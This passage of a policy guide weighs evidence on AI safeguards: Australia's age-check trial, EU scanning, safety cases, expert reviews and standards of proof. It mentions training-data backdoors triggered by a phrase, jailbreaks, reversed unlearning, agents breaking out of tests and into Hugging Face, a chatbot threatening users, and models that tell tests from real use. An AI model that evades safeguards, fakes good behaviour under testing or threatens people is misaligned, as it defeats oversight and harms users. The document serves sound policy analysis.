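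The negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent rules too. At least nine governments want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. The Parliament would allow only searches for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. France and Hungary treat grooming as non-negotiable, so the remaining dispute is largely over detecting grooming, the task for which the Commission had the weakest evidence in 2022. The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December.

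### Age checks for Australia's under-16 rules

In November 2024, before a government-funded trial of age checks had produced results, Australia's Parliament voted to bar children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The ban took effect only in December 2025, which left time to use the results. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial. In June 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the technology could work, but it gave no data on accuracy, as Guardian Australia noted in *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*. The full ten-volume report came later.

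The Australian Government's press release *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* said that age assurance "is effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit and unsuitable content, but gave no error rates. It also said that tools exist to deal with circumvention methods such as forged documents and VPNs (services that hide a user's location).

The trial covered more than 60 products from 48 companies. Some check documents, others infer age from a person's online activity, and others estimate it, mostly from a photograph of the face. The volume on estimation, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), describes tests on school students and on "mystery shoppers", people who tried the products while posing as ordinary users. One of its tables shows how often six companies' systems judged a face to be 16 or older:

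| True age | Tests | Judged 16 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |

A 16-year-old is thus only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a 15-year-old. If a platform thought a user equally likely to be 15 or 16, a pass would raise the probability that the user is 16 from 50% to 54%. Performance across the market was probably worse, because the table leaves out two companies whose systems did so badly that the testers thought including them would unfairly skew the results. Officials writing rules for a whole market need to know about the bad products too.

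The report calls it a fundamental misunderstanding to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit, and recommends a buffer. A platform might accept anyone whose estimated age is 19 or more, refuse those who look far too young, and send everybody in between to a second check, such as an identity document. This would let fewer children through, but many users aged 16 to 18 would have to take the second check. The report's reasoning is slightly muddled here. It recommends a limit of 19 partly because younger users who are old enough to have an account were too often turned away, but a higher limit would turn away more of them.

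Inconsistent figures are another sign of haste. The systems wrongly refused 8.5% of 16-year-olds according to the text but 13.9% according to the table, and the number of facial tests is 28,514 in one place and 27,457 in another. The summary page is more misleading. It highlights an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems, but the average error for 15-year-olds across the six companies was 3.0 years. It also reports that most systems correctly accepted at least 92% of adults at an age limit of 18, but the new law's limit is 16, and the page gives no false positive rate for that limit.

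The trial's summary and the press release overstated its results, but the measurements themselves did not. The government's claim about protection also went beyond the trial, which tested products and did not measure whether children saw less harmful content. The overview of *Age Assurance Technology Trial* states that the report makes no policy recommendations, yet its first finding is that age assurance can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively". Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial* reports that the industry welcomed the findings while some academics objected. The Free Speech Union of Australia, which opposes the ban, complains that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer itself and that some advisers resigned in protest. These criticisms of the process are fair, but they don't undermine the table above, which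 the trial itself published and which is the most damaging evidence against the government's summary.

The ban's results have been modest so far. The government first announced that platforms had removed 4.7 million suspected underage accounts in a month. A survey by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, then found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% around the start of the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026. But 81.5% had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Both figures can be true because the law bans accounts, and some platforms can be used without one. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reported a separate study in which more than 85% of under-16s were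 still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts and others through alternative or shared ones.

Part of the explanation may have little to do with how accurate the age checks are. In *Australia’s teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle*, Kaye (2026) reported for Reuters that the testing firm KJR, which had worked on the trial, opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms after the ban began. KJR gave the user's age as 16 and was never asked for proof. The tenth platform, Kick, required proof before it would open an account. The regulator had advised platforms to begin with checks that cause little inconvenience, such as guessing a user's age range from online activity, and to ask for a face scan or document only if something looks wrong. The accuracy of the scan or document check makes no difference for users whom the first check never flags.

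Meta, which owns Instagram, objected that the accounts in KJR's study claimed a permitted age and may not have behaved as a real child's would. That objection is reasonable, and the sample was small, with 50 accounts across nine platforms, or five or six each. The study shows that a child who enters a false birthdate can get an account, at least at first, but it doesn't show how many such children the platforms would find later. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the trial, told Kaye that companies were always expected to start with accounts that declared an age under 16 and reach the others by the middle of the year, so later surveys may show better results.

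Some advisers told Kaye that they had warned throughout the trial about the lack of tests for real-life circumvention, which includes false birthdates. One of them, Colm Gannon of the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, said they "kept on being told" that such testing was not part of the trial. The trial did examine attempts to fool the software with fake faces, but the press release's assurance about circumvention did not mention that a child can avoid the software altogether by entering a false birth year.

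The government blames the platforms. It has moved to double the maximum penalty and to let the regulator compel companies to provide evidence of what they do to keep children out (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*). In October the regulator was preparing a case against the owners of four platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). On 3 November the country's highest court began hearing challenges to the law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The power to demand evidence may be the most useful of these measures, because the regulator could use it to find out how often each platform's first check leads to a second.

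### The errors that recur

The same few mistakes appear in all three areas, and a reader with no technical training could have found most of them before the decision:

| Error | Where it occurred | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for several tasks | Workado's 98% for every kind of text; "detection" for known images, new images and grooming | Ask for a separate result for each task |
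| A supplier's own test set | Turnitin, Thorn, Microsoft | Ask who chose the test material, and have an outsider repeat a small part of the test |
| The wrong population | Academic prose for marketing copy; English chats for all of Europe | Compare the people or material tested with those the policy covers (what GRADE calls indirectness) |
| An ignored base rate | Thorn's 99.9%; accusations that rest on a flag alone | Count the right and wrong flags expected in actual use |
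| A missing error rate | Workado's 98%, and the 53% that replaced it; the Australian press release | Ask for missed cases and false alarms at the same setting |
| No realistic evader | False birthdates in Australia; altered pictures in the EU | Let somebody try to get round the whole system |
| Accuracy presented as protection | The Australian press release | Ask what happens after the tool gives its verdict, and who has measured it |
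| An old figure for a new tool | The 61% from 2023 in articles from 2026 | Ask for the date and version |

Opponents of a safeguard also make these mistakes, as the last row shows. For example, a campaigner who quotes the German police figure as a software error rate is using one number for several things.

Some of these checks are much easier than others. Asking Workado for its false positive rate would have taken one email. Measuring how common abuse images are in private messages would require inspecting those messages, which is the practice in dispute. A legislator can still do the calculation with several plausible base rates. If most flags are wrong under all of them, the exact rate hardly matters.

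Knowing the error rates may not change a government's decision. Australia's government had the table of error rates three months before the ban began, and went ahead. That can be reasonable, since a law that removes some children's accounts may be worth having even if it misses many. But voters who had heard only that the technology was "effective" had no reason to expect that most children would still be on the platforms the following autumn. The government then had to explain this as the platforms' failure.

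Accuracy tests alone would not have shown that platforms rarely ask users to prove their age. To find that out beforehand, the government would have needed to run a pilot on at least one real platform, with teenagers who were allowed to enter false birth dates.

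## Combining evidence of unequal quality

An official who has checked every report for these errors may still have a dozen that disagree. Some describe laboratory attacks, and others rely on company records, expert opinion or a single incident. GRADE, medicine's procedure for rating a body of evidence, works best when several studies measure the same outcome, which is rare for AI safeguards. Policymakers therefore also rely on expert reviews, in which specialists weigh the research, and on safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that one system is safe enough. Both methods can fail if the specialists or developers treat every report as independent evidence.

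### Why counting studies misleads

The simplest way to combine studies is to count how many favour a safeguard and how many don't, but this gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Among the four studies in the scam-filter example, the count would be three to one for the filter, because only the students measured a blocking rate below the required 80%. However, the two highest figures came from flawed studies, and only the students tried to evade the filter.

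Counting studies for and against a safeguard can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose an update halves a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and five laboratories each compare the old and new versions using 520 prompts per version. By Kaur's calculation, each laboratory has only about a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. The most likely outcome is that one laboratory reports an improvement and four report no clear difference, which would be counted as four to one against an update that worked. The chance that a majority of the five laboratories detect the improvement is only about 8%. With 25 laboratories, that chance falls below 1%, so adding laboratories would make the count less reliable.

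A finding of "no clear difference" often means only that the study was too small to detect one, but counting the studies for and against a safeguard treats that finding as evidence against it. Pooling the five laboratories' prompts would raise the chance of detecting the improvement to about two in three.

### When three reports are worth one

Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a filter works and that it doesn't. Three teams test it, and each gets a result that is four times as probable if the filter works (a likelihood ratio of 4). If the results are independent, the buyer can multiply the ratios:

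1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Multiplying the evidence from the three reports gives odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% probability, that the filter works. But if the reports are a vendor's paper, a news story about it and a consultant's summary of it, they all describe one test, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. A buyer who multiplied would have underestimated the chance that the filter doesn't work by a factor of about 13.

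Many real cases fall between these two. The general rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio of the second result *given the first*, then by the ratio of the third given both. The later ratios shrink towards 1 when a single mistake could have produced all the results.

A shared test set is a common source of such mistakes. Say three teams each draw a sample from the same public collection of harmful requests. There is a 10% chance that the vendor trained its filter on the collection, in which case even a poor filter passes every time. Otherwise, a poor filter has a one in six chance of passing each test by luck. A good filter always passes. The chance that a poor filter passes once is

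0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25

so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, as before. The chance that it passes three times is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.104

so three passes together have a ratio of 9.6, not 64, and the buyer's confidence rises to 91%. If a hundred more teams used the same collection, the ratio still could not exceed 10, because none of them would have ruled out the possibility that the vendor had trained on it. One team with its own requests would add more than all hundred.

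A shared funder matters most when the funder decides which results to publish. If a vendor pays for ten independent tests and releases three passes, a poor filter with a 25% chance of passing each test would get at least three passes about 47% of the time. The three published passes then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2, even though the teams worked separately and reported honestly.

Tests of the same model version may be independent evidence about that version, but if the vendor has since replaced it, they are all out of date in the same way. Averaging more of them does not reduce the resulting error.

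It can be hard to see that several documents rely on the same study. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reports that skilled attackers with ten tries get past safeguards about half the time, and the full 2026 edition repeats the figure. Both credit a study by Zou and colleagues, which Anthropic had also cited. An official who found the figure in all three places would have one source for it. Bengio and colleagues name the study under their chart, so a reader can quickly trace the figure to it.

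### Expert reviews

In an expert review, specialists trace and weigh the sources for policymakers. The best-known review on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025.

Because the field moves quickly, Bengio and colleagues also used sources that had not been peer-reviewed. They listed six signs of a high-quality source: it makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods clearly, states its limitations, and has influenced other scientists. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) condenses these to originality, impact and transparency.

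Transparency is the most useful of the three for judging whether a result is true, because readers can check a method only if the researchers describe it. Originality and impact are weaker signs. A second team that repeats a known attack and gets the same result makes no original contribution, yet that may be exactly the evidence a regulator needs. Impact also takes time, and a result may be widely cited even though nobody has repeated it. None of the six signs covers whether anyone has reproduced the finding or who paid for it. An asterisk partly fills the second gap by marking any reference that an AI company published, and any preprint if at least half its authors work for such companies. The study by Zou and colleagues has an asterisk.

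More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on the full report. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, all of which sell systems that the report assesses. The writers kept full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. The report received much broader scrutiny than a conference paper does, but the reviewers checked a summary of the evidence and did not repeat the experiments.

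Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that safeguards are improving but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. They review 17 kinds of safeguard and list a weakness alongside nearly every benefit. Content filters are "very effective" at reducing accidents and misuse, but some attacks defeat them. Human oversight is essential in some critical uses, but people tend to trust the machine too much and cannot keep up with fast decisions. Developers have trained nearly all leading models against known attacks, but have made little use of methods that inspect a model's internal workings or mathematically prove its properties. Because each safeguard has weaknesses, Bengio and colleagues favour layering several, which they call defence-in-depth.

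The November update reached similar conclusions, with more detail on how little some attacks require. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when somebody uses a particular phrase. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Layered safeguards can also fail if an attacker designs a separate trick for each layer. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have few shared ways of measuring how well safeguards work in practice.

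These conclusions are a good starting point for a legislator who needs to know what kinds of safeguard exist and how each tends to fail. They are less useful to a buyer, because "very effective" is stated without an error rate, the type of attacker or the version tested. They also go out of date. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and later tests of newer models have found much lower success rates for some attacks. Anyone citing the report should give the date of the evidence as well as the publication date.

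### Proposals for consensus bodies

Bommasani distinguishes synthesis, which gathers what studies have found, from consensus, which is general agreement among experts based on that evidence. He regards the *International AI Safety Report* as the best synthesis available but argues that AI policy has no proper way of forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do this because it attracts more AI researchers than any other meeting, with over 16,000 attending in 2024.

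His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument, without voting. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, describe the rival interpretations and attach the dissenters' comments. The main fault of a vote is that it would give the same weight to someone who had studied a question for years and someone who had read one abstract about it. Reporting disagreements in this way also lets readers see whether the experts agreed readily or compromised on a vague sentence.

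NeurIPS would be an awkward host because AI companies help fund it, employ many of its attendees, and have a strong interest in AI policy. Bommasani acknowledges this and believes the conference could manage it as it manages conflicts of interest in paper reviews, but a reviewer's link to one paper is much easier to manage than an industry's link to the whole conference.

The United Nations has since created a body closer to the IPCC, a panel of 40 experts from all regions. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026 on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief about the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates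 what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

That separation is right for evidence from one event, but the press release is less careful. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a claim about a trend. One incident can show that agents can break out of a test, but not how often they do so or whether safeguards in general are getting worse. The panel also drew on wider research, so the claim may be true, but a minister who quotes it should ask for that research and not cite the incident as proof.

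### Safety cases and the five steps

Unlike a review, which covers a whole field, a safety case concerns one system in one use. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". A developer can use a safety case to argue that the model is too weak to do the harm in question, or that safeguards will prevent it. METR based its October opinion that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so the opinion would support the first argument much better than the second.

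*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a filter will stop beginners from getting instructions for a weapon. The evidence is that 20 professional testers each spent 200 hours trying to get them and failed. The argument is that professionals are better at this than beginners, so beginners will fail too. Writing out the argument reveals a weakness that the evidence alone does not. A beginner might have 2,000 hours, or might copy an attack that a better professional posted online.

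The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that lead up to such a case:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", together with the kind of attacker and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and others keep the first two working over time.
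3. Gather evidence that they suffice, such as attacks by red teams on the whole system and on its parts, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or review what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new attacks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, and show the reasoning to outsiders. The institute also sees value in publishing it, with cuts if necessary.

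Stating the requirement first prevents a developer from later choosing one that its results happen to meet. The steps also call for several kinds of evidence, which are less likely to share a flaw than several tests of the same kind. But the steps leave the developer to decide how much evidence is enough, and it can't determine that from a red-team failure rate alone.

### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

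*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could get from such results to a decision. Staff of the AI Security Institute co-wrote the paper. In its hypothetical example, a developer has a chatbot that could help a "novice", somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards in place, the chatbot adds no more than a set amount to the harm expected each year.

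Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need to make. A red team then tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how many each member gets and how long it takes. Banning testers' accounts would slow the testing, so the developer instead adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The result is a curve showing how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

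An "uplift model" turns this delay into risk:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they persist. If an unguarded chatbot would give someone a certain chance of success after six weeks, the guarded one gives the same chance after six weeks plus the time spent evading safeguards. The developer calculates the harm expected with the guarded chatbot and subtracts the harm expected if the chatbot did not exist.

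Suppose experts expect ten attempts a year, each of which would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Suppose also that half of the attackers give up after 6 weeks and the other half after 18, and that the red team finds that evading the safeguards triples the time needed. An attacker would then get as far in 18 weeks with the guarded chatbot as in 6 weeks with the unguarded one.

| | Chance of success after 6 weeks | After 18 weeks | Expected harm per year |
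|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 0.4% | $25 million |
| Unguarded chatbot | 1% | 5% | $300 million |
| Guarded chatbot | 0.2% | 1% | $60 million |

The guarded chatbot adds $35 million a year to the expected harm. If the limit is $50 million, the developer may release it. But with the same red-team results, it would fail if the experts had expected 20 attempts instead of ten, because the added harm would be $70 million. It would also fail, at $60 million, if every attacker persisted for 18 weeks.

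The developer also needs a plan for when a safeguard breaks. Clymer and colleagues propose that it keep testing after release and correct any problem within a month, restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, a method that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared, and the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. A one-month deadline was therefore fast enough in the simulation, but they chose it arbitrarily. They also warn that the approach suits slow routes to harm. If an attacker needs only a few answers and a few days, the developer will respond too late.

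The safety case relies on judgement at almost every stage. Four of the supporting statements, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's inputs are cautious, are supported only by "expert assessment". Another assumes that models cannot yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That assumption has become harder to defend since 2025, because Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This example shows the main advantage of a safety case, which is that a reader who learns something new can find the claim it affects and see what else depends on it.

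A safety case that depends on many claims can also be unconvincing as a whole, even if each claim looks solid. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

### Objections to safety cases

A developer that sets out to show its product is safe tends to find reasons to believe it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work.

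Defenders reply that a written argument gives outsiders something to criticize. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case for gaps and confirm that its evidence is genuine, and that a shared registry store the approved versions for oversight bodies. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the testers earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the company. These measures help, but a reviewer who sees only the document will struggle to notice a danger that the developer never considered. A regulator could also pay a second team to use the same evidence to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. If that case is about as convincing as the developer's, the evidence has not shown whether the system is safe.

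Another objection is that the numbers are guesses that look like measurements. Nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon with a chatbot next year, yet "$35 million" looks precise. Clymer and colleagues say they use a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They believe an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that developers can choose cautious inputs, though too much caution produces false alarms and needless burdens.

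In the invented example, the safeguards reduce the added harm from $275 million to $35 million, or by 87%. Doubling the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles both amounts but leaves the 87% unchanged. Such a model can therefore be a fair guide to which of two safeguards is better, even if it can't reliably show whether either is good enough. To help policymakers judge whether a safeguard is good enough, developers should publish a range of estimates and name the inputs that would reverse the decision.

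Experts can share blind spots, which can weaken both safety cases and expert reviews. If ten specialists learned the subject from the same few papers, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. The bodies that assess AI safeguards also share people and staff. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and the AI Security Institute helped write the example safety case and provides part of the report's secretariat. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't make the bodies' conclusions wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting people from other fields, asking for their estimates separately before they meet, and publishing disagreements, as the IPCC does. Paying outsiders who find ways past a safeguard also helps, because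 they may not share the experts' assumptions.

There are also doubts about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues describe as contested. An aircraft behaves as its designers specified until they change it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A government department that builds a service on a company's model may not even know when the company updates it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that even leading companies often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. If nobody revisits a safety case after an incident, it shows only what the developer believed beforehand. The AI Security Institute accepts this, and describes a safety case as an ongoing process in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

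### When good sources conflict

Two careful studies can have different results because they addressed different questions. A reader should compare the task, adversary and version used in each study before averaging their results.

OpenAI reported that its open models, which anyone can download, did not reach its threshold for high danger even after it retrained them for harmful purposes. Other researchers have found that retraining easily removes the safeguards of such models. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI measured how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, while the others measured how hard it was to remove them.

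"Unlearning" can look either useful or useless depending on the adversary. It can make a model much safer if people can use the model only through a company's website, but it offers little protection against someone who has the weights and can retrain the model.

Suppose one laboratory finds that a detector catches 95% of cloned voices and another finds that it catches 60%. The average, 77.5%, may not match the detector's performance in any real situation. If the first laboratory used studio recordings and the second used telephone calls, a bank that takes calls should rely on the 60% figure rather than the average. If the reason for the gap is unclear, the laboratories can exchange recordings and repeat their tests. If each then gets the other's original result, the recordings explain the gap. If the results don't change, the laboratories probably ran the detector differently, for example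 with different versions or thresholds.

When nobody can explain why studies disagree, averaging their results is defensible if the studies are sound, independent and about the same question. Readers should also see the full range of results, because the result in the next setting could fall anywhere within it. A regulator who has to protect people in every setting should plan for the worst result in that range.

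How much a single failure matters depends on the claim. If a vendor states that nobody can get its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and two laboratories independently reproduce an attack that does, the claim is false, no matter how many requests the chatbot refused earlier. If the vendor had claimed only that the chatbot answers fewer than 1% of such requests, the same attack would not refute the claim, because it allows for some failures.

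A second laboratory should try to reproduce a single reported failure, because it may be a scoring error or may come from a version that the vendor never released. The laboratory should test the version on sale and have a specialist confirm that the model's answer would work.

A reproduced attack can still make a vendor's claim about how often its safeguard fails out of date. Once people share the attack, the safeguard fails more often for those who copy it, so the vendor has to measure the failure rate again. A patch that blocks the attack does not restore the claim that nobody can get past the safeguard, because the vendor's earlier tests missed this attack and may have missed others.

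## How much proof to require, and from whom

An official who has weighed the evidence correctly still has to decide whether it is enough. The strength of evidence is how far it should change somebody's mind, and the standard of proof is how strong it has to be before it can justify a decision. GRADE panels separate the two when they move from a certainty rating to a recommendation. Courts also separate them, so the same testimony can be enough to win a civil lawsuit but not to convict someone of a crime.

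### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a safeguard works well enough for its purpose. Let L be the loss from relying on a safeguard that fails, and B the loss from rejecting one that works, each compared with what the right decision would have brought. Relying on the safeguard then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and rejecting it has an expected loss of p × B. Relying on it is better if

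(1 − p) × L < p × B

which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (L + B)

The odds that the safeguard works have to exceed L ÷ B. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 50%, which matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The law professor John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968.

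In an invented low-stakes case, a photo-sharing site is considering a detector that would add the words "possibly AI-made" under some pictures. The label hides nothing, and users can ask the site to remove the label. If the site adopts a poor detector, it will spend $20,000 on complaints. If it rejects a good one, its users will lose $80,000 to sellers who post fake pictures. The threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. The site can reasonably go ahead based on a flawed vendor study, even if it thinks the detector is probably poor.

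The threshold is much higher if a developer wants to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, and the case for release depends on a filter. Suppose releasing the model with an inadequate filter adds a 2% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, so L is $20 billion. If a regulator holds the model back for three months even though the filter works, the public loses $200 million in benefits. The threshold is then 20 ÷ 20.2, or about 99%, which is odds of 100 to 1 that the filter works.

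A regulator who starts out undecided would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. If an inadequate filter fails in 0.1% of trials and an adequate one in 0.05%, the regulator would need about 9,200 independent trials without a failure, according to Kaur's table of sample sizes. But no number of trials would be enough if there were a 10% chance that the developer had trained an inadequate filter to pass them, since the ratio could then never exceed 10.

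The threshold also depends on the alternative. Suppose the same model is already public without a filter, and the regulator is deciding whether to require one. Requiring a filter that fails would waste $5 million and make some people careless, while rejecting one that works would deprive the public of protection worth $500 million. The threshold is then about a 1% chance that the filter works. The same evidence can therefore justify requiring a filter but fall far short of justifying a release that depends on it. When a company says that regulators already consider its filter good enough to mandate, a legislator should ask which of these decisions the regulators were making.

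### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a safeguard either works or doesn't, but most safeguards work to some degree. A fuller calculation would assign a probability and a loss to each level of performance. It would also need a value for p, and experts may disagree about p enough to change the decision. If one expert estimates 90% and another 99.5%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 99% threshold. It is useful for the regulator to know that the decision depends on this disagreement, but the formula cannot resolve it.

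Total losses also don't show who suffers them. A company gets most of the benefit of an early release, while people outside it bear much of the risk. A student has not agreed to a cheating detector, just as a defendant has not agreed to a forensic method, so a university may set a higher standard of proof than the total losses alone would justify.

The formula covers one decision at a time. If regulators approve 50 models a year, each with a 1% chance of having an inadequate safeguard, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one inadequate safeguard is 39%. People also respond to the standard. Developers who know that regulators will approve a filter without good tests have little reason to run them.

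As the loss L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, so anyone can make it impossible to meet by assuming a bad enough catastrophe. Rejecting a safeguard can also do great harm, for example if the delayed model would have helped to stop an epidemic. A regulator should therefore justify the figures it uses for both L and B, and publish them.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

The best-known argument about standards of proof for AI was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Opponents said nobody had shown such harm was likely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

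Shortly before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that for "highly committal policy", evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also noted that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds that American and European rules used to decide which models to cover.

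Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they ask for. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine flights without a disaster are too few to rule out a failure rate of 28% with 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three.

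Casper and colleagues argued that industries have historically used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 proposal had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Its publishers later added a general note about unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

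The tobacco comparison shows that interested parties can abuse a high standard of proof, which is a good reason to check who is asking for one. It does not show how high the standard should be. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying strong evidence. In 2024, the evidence that AI will enable mass-casualty attacks was much thinner.

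Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (for example, by banning a release), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (for example, by requiring them to register a model or report incidents). They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

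They propose 15 such rules. Developers would have to assess risks, let outsiders do the same, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and monitor their models after release. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

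The formula supports the distinction. If a government makes a harmless model's developer fill in forms, the loss is small, so a fairly low probability of danger is enough to justify the forms. The loss from banning a harmless model is far larger. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the burden of some process rules practically negligible. Registration takes little work, but a serious outside assessment can occupy scarce, skilled staff for months. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these things. That answer is good for OpenAI or Google but weaker for a small company covered by a badly drawn rule.

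They also defend thresholds based on computing power as perhaps the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. A crude threshold mostly creates some unnecessary paperwork when used for a process rule, but when used for a ban it could block a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

In July 2025, all 17 signatories of the 2024 proposal published a revised position with three new co-authors. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and they listed many of their own outside affiliations. They no longer called for a "high evidentiary standard". They urged policymakers to make major developers disclose more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, to monitor harm afterwards, and to legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

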